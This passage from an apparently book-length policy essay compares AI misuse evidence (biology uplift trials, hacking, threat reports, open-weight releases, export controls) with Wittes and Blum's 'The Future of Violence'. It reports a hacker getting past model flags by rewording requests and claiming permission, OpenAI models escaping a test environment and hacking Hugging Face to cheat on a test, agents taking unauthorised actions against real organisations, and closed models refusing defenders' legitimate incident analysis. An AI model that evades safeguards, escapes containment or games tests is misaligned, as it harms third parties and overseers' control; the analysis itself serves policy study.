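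Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core sequence of tasks. The ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet group's was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting success by about three quarters or more than doubling it. The team had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. Because so few people did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

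There were signs of a smaller benefit. In the cell-culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is the most likely explanation, but the data do not rule out no benefit.

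Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show what healthy cells look like and how to handle them. Over the weeks, the participants with AI came to think less of its help, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

This looks like evidence for tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire through practice and can't easily get from text, though bad advice was also part of the trouble. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a study for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went back to the trial's transcripts. They found that the models had often given wrong instructions, and that models from 2026 gave more accurate ones. The trial's result therefore partly reflects a weakness that is smaller in newer models.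 Only a new trial could show whether better advice would lead more novices to finish.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory with ten staff who were new to laboratory work. The difference between those with AI and those with only the internet was not significant, as one would expect with ten people. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) mentions internal studies in which novices with AI succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used it more did better. It gives no figures for a comparison group, and the heavier users may just have been more persistent. Hong and colleagues found no such link between AI use and success in the cell-culture task.

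These trials leave out much of what an attacker would have to do. Hong and colleagues provided an equipped laboratory and materials, and nobody had to hide what they were doing, which made the trial easier than a real attempt. But it was also harder in some ways, because participants could work only during fixed sessions and could not ask another person for help, while an attacker might have years and a few accomplices. Hong and colleagues say that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

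Risk may not rise in proportion to uplift. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, forecasters said that if a future version of the trial found that AI made novices five times as successful, they would associate this with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it is reasonable if skill is only one of several things an attacker needs.

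### Answers and plans

AI helps novices much more when the work is answering questions or writing plans. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight sets of tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, and the odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high as with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite the safeguards.

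Novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four tests for which Zhang and colleagues had expert results. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI. The study was also only partly randomised, and ten of the novices did all the multiple-choice and written work, alternating between working with and without AI. Still, the effect is large enough that these weaknesses are unlikely to explain all of it.

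The UK AI Security Institute reports a similar figure for a task closer to laboratory work, in which non-experts wrote instructions for a virology experiment. The odds of producing feasible instructions were 4.7 times as high for those with AI as for those using only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Institute staff carried out some AI-written instructions in a laboratory to check the scoring.

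The two kinds of result are compatible, because *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance* tested whether people could do the work, while the computer-based studies tested whether they could describe it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. The physical result matters more for the book's argument, since describing the work does not by itself harm anyone. But knowledge is one of the barriers to an attack, and on present evidence AI lowers it more than any other.

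The same review suggests that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. They already know how to work in a laboratory, so they might need less help than novices. Anthropic tested similar people in 2026, before releasing Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations. It asked biologists with doctoral-level training, but no background in weapons or defence, to write complete instructions for a hard virology task. Six had only the internet, ten had an earlier model and 12 had Mythos without its safeguards. Graders checked for 18 possible errors, any of which would make the procedure fail.

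The Mythos group made 4.3 of these fatal errors on average, compared with 6.6 in the group with the earlier model, and did significantly better than the internet group. But nobody produced a complete set of instructions. A plan with four fatal errors still fails, although its writer has fewer to find than if there were seven, and might discover some of them in the lab.

Mythos made an average of four critical errors when it did the task alone, about the same as the biologists who used it. Zhang and colleagues also found that models often outscored the novices they were assisting. People may be getting less out of these systems than they could, so uplift could grow just because users learn to rely on them more.

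Wittes also thought attackers lacked imagination, which is harder to test. Anthropic had over a dozen specialists try to develop catastrophic scenarios with Mythos. They found it very good at summarising research and producing ideas quickly, but poor at telling promising ideas from implausible ones. In a separate trial, ten biologists wrote detailed plans with its help, and expert graders judged that none of the plans had both benefited greatly from the model and was likely to succeed. An attacker with more ideas but no better judgement might waste a lot of time. However, both trials were small, Anthropic ran them on its own product, and they provide little evidence about models released since.

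### Hacking

Cybersecurity has much less controlled evidence, although it is the field where AI misuse is easiest to find. In *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, Schachner (2026) followed one undergraduate with no hacking experience who used AI agents to try to match the standard of a national hacking competition. The case study can show how a beginner uses the tools, but it cannot measure uplift because it had only one participant and no comparison group.

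Most other evidence comes from tests of models working alone. According to the UK AI Security Institute, the best models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level hacking tasks in late 2023 and about half of them two years later. In 2025 the institute tested the first model that could complete tasks normally requiring more than ten years of experience. Models still did badly at multi-stage attacks on a simulated network. These tests leave out the human user, but that matters less for hacking than for biology, because hacking involves no physical work and the user needs little skill if the model can carry out the whole task.

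Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the existing trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear. These findings support the idea that AI can perform skilled offensive work, but they do not show that amateurs were using it to do such work. Few amateurs could have tried with this model, because Anthropic had restricted access to it.

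### Who has actually misused AI?

In its August 2025 report on misuse of its AI models, Anthropic described a criminal who used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from organisations and extort money from them. The criminal targeted at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and some demands exceeded $500,000. Another criminal used Claude to develop ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, and sold it to others for between $400 and $1,200. Anthropic thought this person could not have made working malware without AI.

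The ransomware seller is the closest match to Blum's prediction, having apparently wanted to commit a crime, lacked the skill and got it from AI. But the harm was theft and extortion, and no one in either case was attempting mass killing. These attackers are Little Brothers of the more ordinary kind, like the webcam blackmailer Mijangos.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code to attack about 30 targets, succeeding in a small number of cases. The company estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work. A government that already employs hackers can use AI to attack faster and at larger scale, but it could already attack without it. The case is evidence that AI is useful for espionage, but it does not show power passing from states to individuals. It instead supports Blum's remark that states may gain the most from new technology. OpenAI was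 more sceptical that the attacks it saw were new, concluding in an October 2025 report that attackers mostly added AI to familiar methods to work faster.

Threat reports describe real attackers, which laboratory trials cannot do. But a company sees only the misuse it detects on its own service, so it misses anyone who runs a downloaded model on a private computer. It also chooses which cases to publish, and it rarely knows what the attacker could have done without AI. The reports therefore show that some kinds of misuse happen, but not how common they are or how much AI adds to attacks overall.

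The theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October 2026 shows how misleading the label "AI attack" can be. The FBI blamed North Korea, as The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft...* (November 2026). According to Futurism's November 2026 account of Binance's own investigation, the thieves spent months preparing, held sham job interviews and hijacked an AI tool that belonged to Binance. Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (November 2026) that only the hijacking was new and that the other steps needed no AI.

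If the FBI is right, the attacker was a state working patiently, so the theft is almost no evidence of what a lone amateur can do. It fits a different part of Wittes and Blum's argument, that people become vulnerable through the technologies they depend on. Binance had given an AI tool enough access to make it worth hijacking, and the thieves did not need a better model than anyone else's to exploit that access.

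## Open models and AI controls compared with the book's proposals

Few writers have connected *The Future of Violence* with AI. Wittes and Blum do not appear to have published anything that applies the book's argument to AI models or takes a position on how their proposals compare with AI policy.

The clearest link is Phil Torres's essay *Omniviolence Is Coming and the World Isn't Ready* (Nautilus, 2019). Torres, a scholar of global catastrophic risks, opens with the book's version of the Mijangos case, in which the webcam blackmailer works from Nigeria. He connects it with "omniviolence", the political scientist Daniel Deudney's word for what happens when very few people can kill very many. His main example comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who imagined three people sending ten million tiny armed drones into New York. If a tenth of the drones found a target, they would kill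 a million people.

Torres lists advanced AI among the coming weapons, but he also considers using it for defence. He discusses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon", a system of universal surveillance in which AI analyses the recordings. He also suggests letting a superintelligent machine govern, though he admits the idea is fantastical. Wittes and Blum want to keep the state, whereas Torres doubts that it will survive. He agrees with their account of the problem more than with their solution, and he wrote too early to consider who should be able to download a powerful language model.

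Other resemblances are looser. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned of "a genius in everyone's pocket" who could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. This is close to the image of nuclear weapons in everyone's pockets that Wittes borrowed from Fearon, but the similarity does not show that Amodei had read either of them. Lawfare, which Wittes edits, publishes Tom Uren's cybersecurity newsletter. In two columns from 2026, Uren reaches conclusions much like the book's without mentioning it.

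### With and without an intermediary

A company that runs a model on its own servers is an intermediary in the book's sense. Every request passes through its computers, so it can monitor what people ask, refuse to answer and ban customers. Once somebody has downloaded an open-weight model, no company can do this. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a forum post from February 2026, describes the defences that then fail. Users can retrain the model until it stops refusing and leave out the separate filters that check a hosted model's answers. Nobody can ban them, because they can download the model anonymously.

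Releasing a model is also irreversible because, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary*, people can keep copying the weights indefinitely. Licences do not reliably prevent misuse. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but people allegedly used its models for Chinese military purposes. Users can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident while adapting it to a harmless task.

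Some intermediaries remain. Many people get open models from a few websites, such as Hugging Face, and many would have to rent the hardware to run the largest ones. A government could pressure the websites and hardware providers, but it could not recover the copies people had already made. The security researcher Joshua Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, expects criminals to start selling access to open models, as they already sell malware. These sellers would also be intermediaries, but they would have little reason to help the police.

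The contrast can make hosted models sound safer than they are. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a young man in Addis Ababa who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to hack at least 14 companies. His instructions were often vague, and Claude supplied much of the skill he seemed to lack. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one usage policy violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, he reworded the request and insisted he had permission to test the systems. Investigators learned his name because he had edited his CV on the server he used for the attacks.

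He closely resembles the attacker Wittes and Blum imagined, an individual of modest skill who breaks into the computers of strangers on another continent. The companies' monitoring resembles the platform surveillance that Wittes and Blum recommend. It failed for the reason Wittes gave about gene synthesis machines, whose data he said would mean little without information about the user. A security tester and a criminal may type the same request, and a company can't tell them apart without knowing who they are and whether they have permission. This single case does not show how many other attackers the monitoring stopped.

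A company hosting a model could at least ask users for proof of permission, but with an open model somebody would have to monitor users' own computers. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, expects governments with far more powerful AI to find any terrorists who use an older open model. The forum post replies that this would require worldwide surveillance within about two years, which no country could impose alone. It would also fail to meet Wittes's conditions for acceptable surveillance, because inspecting everyone's private computer is closer to searching every house than to monitoring a shared platform, such as by scanning mail at a sorting office.

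### What restriction can achieve

If open models eventually catch up with restricted ones, restriction mainly delays the spread of their capabilities. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) cites a July report by the UK AI Security Institute that put the leading open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones, depending on the measure. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a similar figure for GLM-5.3, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, on cybersecurity alone. A 2024 estimate by Epoch AI ranged from five to 22 months.

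Half a year helps only defenders who can act within it. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that many systems go months or years without receiving available security fixes. Uren concludes that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should focus on making computer systems more secure. His argument is about hacking. It is less comforting for biology, because software updates can't protect a population from a new disease.

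The alternative is to control the release of the weights. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers, in which a developer may release a model more openly as the evidence for its safety improves. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes one way to gather such evidence. Before OpenAI released its open model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers trained versions of the model to be as dangerous as they could make them. They gave one version web browsing and practice on tasks related to creating biological threats, and trained another on hacking competitions. Both did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level for biological risk.

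This is a better test than checking whether the released model refuses bad requests, since an attacker would remove the refusals first. But it measures only what OpenAI's staff could achieve with 2025 methods, and the company can't withdraw the model if somebody finds a better one. The test was also voluntary. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company may freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

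American policy had been more relaxed. President Biden's 2023 executive order set reporting requirements for developers of advanced models. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, advised against restricting open weights for the time being and recommended monitoring the risks. President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025.

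### Do more eyes make a model safer?

In the 2010 biosecurity paper, Wittes noted that open-source software, whose code anyone can read and change, is often more secure than software whose makers keep the code private. He quoted the open-source slogan "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow" and suggested that it might also apply to biological bugs. He admitted that some people dispute the slogan even for software, and he was not writing about AI.

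Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later used the same comparison to argue that open models are safer than closed ones. *Open-Access AI*, a Lawfare article by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), finds that the comparison holds only in part. Someone who finds a flaw in ordinary source code can read the code, work out why it fails and send the maintainers a correction. A model's weights are a huge set of numbers that nobody can read in this way. Outsiders can find bad behaviour by trying many prompts, and a large community will find more of it than a company's own testers. But they can seldom trace the behaviour to its cause, because developers rarely publish the training data.

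Nobel and colleagues give the example of a model that overuses the word "delve", perhaps because its training text contained a lot of formal Nigerian English. Outsiders can guess at the cause but can't check it. They can fine-tune the model but can't retrain it from the beginning, so a deeper repair still depends on the original developer. *Untangling AI Openness* (2026), a law review article by the same three writers, therefore treats openness as a separate choice for each component of a system, with its own drawbacks and benefits.

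Another difference is that people install security updates to protect themselves, whereas a safety update to an AI model restricts its user, so the person it is meant to stop will keep the old version. Public scrutiny of models therefore helps more with finding faults than with removing them.

Wittes's argument holds up better for defensive uses of open models. In July 2026, several OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face tried to analyse the break-in with leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the work because it involved real attack commands. The company then ran GLM 5.2, an open model from Z.ai, on its own hardware. Uren reports that the model helped staff reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, and that no sensitive data left the company.

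An intermediary that can't tell attackers from defenders will sometimes refuse the defenders. Open models are also cheaper, and they leave fewer companies able to decide who may use AI. The forum post, despite its warnings, calls them an important public good and one of the few checks on the leading AI companies. Existing open models do have these benefits, but that doesn't settle whether a developer should release a much more dangerous one.

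Hacking may be the first area where people have to reconsider. In October 2026, so many critical software flaws were disclosed that the month became known as "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, called it the moment when the cyber risks of AI started to materialise. But he also thought the strain on emergency responders looked like "the system working", because more people were now trying to repair the internet.

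### Early access for defenders

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to its restricted model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers caught up. Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, reports 11 founding partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and 40 further organisations. Anthropic also included non-profit groups that secure open-source software and supported them with $4 million. OpenAI has a similar programme called Trusted Access for Cyber.

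Glasswing closely resembles the book's distributed security, except that a company, Anthropic, does the coordinating that Wittes expected the government to do. ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power* compares the project to a private version of the process by which American officials decide whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it for spying.

Its known effects are mixed. The model found flaws as much as 27 years old in code that people had thought secure. But Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute, concludes that Mythos and similar models have sped up the discovery of flaws without speeding up repairs. In July the project that maintains Linux, the widely used operating system, disclosed 442 vulnerabilities in three days, which AI tools had probably found, according to Uren's newsletter. A programme that discovers flaws faster than people can repair them may leave attackers with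 more to exploit. At least one unauthorised group also gained access to Mythos through a company that supplied Anthropic.

William Galston's worry about unequal protection applies here too. Apple and Microsoft can pay large security teams, while volunteers maintain much of the open-source software that everyone uses. IAPS wants governments to pay for finding flaws in such software and to extend early access to poorer defenders. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* goes further, calling the restrictions excessive and probably counterproductive in the long run. Glasswing does much more for everyone's safety when its partners repair shared software than when they secure only their own systems.

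### Government access before release

The American government has taken a larger role. In June 2026 an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company could not restore them until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October 2026, Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* concluded that this amounted to licensing in practice.

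The American system restrains developers, so it is not quite the licensing that Wittes recommended, which would apply to the people who use a technology. It has more in common with the review of scientific papers before publication. Wittes expected little from such review, partly because foreign journals could print what American ones could not.

Something similar happened with the models. According to *Model Panic*, from R Street, a think tank that favours free markets, Z.ai released GLM 5.2 on 13 June, one day after the Commerce Department acted. R Street puts its performance within one percentage point of the leading American models at about a fifth of the price. The hacking tests show a wider gap. The timing was presumably a coincidence, since training a model takes much longer than a day, but it shows how quickly users could turn to a foreign substitute.

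Saxe objects that the government took away a model that Anthropic's staff monitored around the clock, while nobody could monitor the open models that criminals might use. The government could do this because Anthropic was an intermediary, and the government could order it to close its servers to customers. Regulating people through companies is convenient, but it restrains only those who use the regulated companies and may encourage others to avoid them.

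Nobody outside the government can say whether the withdrawal prevented an attack. In early November 2026, the administration was still declining to explain how the framework worked, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Blum trusts the state more than Little Brothers because it is more accountable, but a secret testing system gives citizens little basis for holding the state accountable.

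### Chinese models and foreign law

Uren thinks the hacker in Addis Ababa, who used American services, could now do the same work with Qwen 3.6, a Chinese model that runs on a user's own computer. Ethiopia would then have authority over the hacker, his victims' countries would have a claim because of the harm, and China would have authority over the developer. In Blum's account of OxOmar, the difficulty was deciding which state should act against one person. An open model also involves a developer in another country, which may have broken no law and cannot withdraw the model.

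China's government has not settled on a policy. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source in a July speech that also asked for "security and controllability". On 16 October Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The controls would cover the deployment of models overseas but not access to them through an online interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that less than a week later, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster announced that the Chinese developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad.

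Under these proposals, a foreigner could use a Chinese company's online service freely, but the company would need permission to let the same person run the model at home. China would keep the intermediary on its own territory. For other governments, this would solve only part of the problem, because the company could monitor their citizens and would answer to Beijing. The proposals also wouldn't affect copies people already have.

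American officials have looked for ways to pressure Chinese developers from a distance. In July they threatened to put some of them on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to foreign organisations. They objected that the companies had trained models on the output of American ones, not that the models were dangerous. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that officials had not carried out the threat by mid-October. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

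This is the long-distance regulation that Blum predicted, relying on chips as her bribery example relied on American banks. The rule may slow the training of future Chinese models, but it is too recent for anyone to know. It cannot affect models already on people's computers. Blum also hoped that states would cooperate, and both governments have some reason to keep dangerous models from criminals, but so far they have mainly acted against each other.

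### Where the comparison fails

Wittes wrote that many laboratories had developed biotechnology in public, with cheap materials. This is roughly how people use AI, but not how companies make the best models. A few firms train those models at great expense, with chips that governments can restrict. In this respect AI is closer to nuclear weapons, with advanced chips in place of enriched uranium. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, people can copy it more easily than they could make a gun or a virus. A government's best chance to control a dangerous model is therefore before its release. Wittes saw no comparable moment for biotechnology, because the knowledge was already public when he wrote.

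The book's attackers are also people, whereas AI can do harm that no person intended. The models that hacked Hugging Face did so to score well on a test, and nobody had told them to attack another company. Bruce Schneier's blog (*Entries Tagged "AI"*) describes a related finding by the UK AI Security Institute, which gave AI agents a single hacking challenge 122 times. In ten of those runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

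Most of Wittes and Blum's proposals do not fit such cases. Punishment deters people who fear prison, and background checks require a personal history to examine. Better attribution would lead investigators to a company that had meant no harm. The book's proposal for legal liability for unsafe software fits better because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. OpenAI had switched off safeguards for the test and failed to contain the models, and a court could hold a company responsible for that kind of carelessness. Liability would be harder to apply to an open model, since the developer, the person who modified it and the person who ran it might be strangers in different countries.
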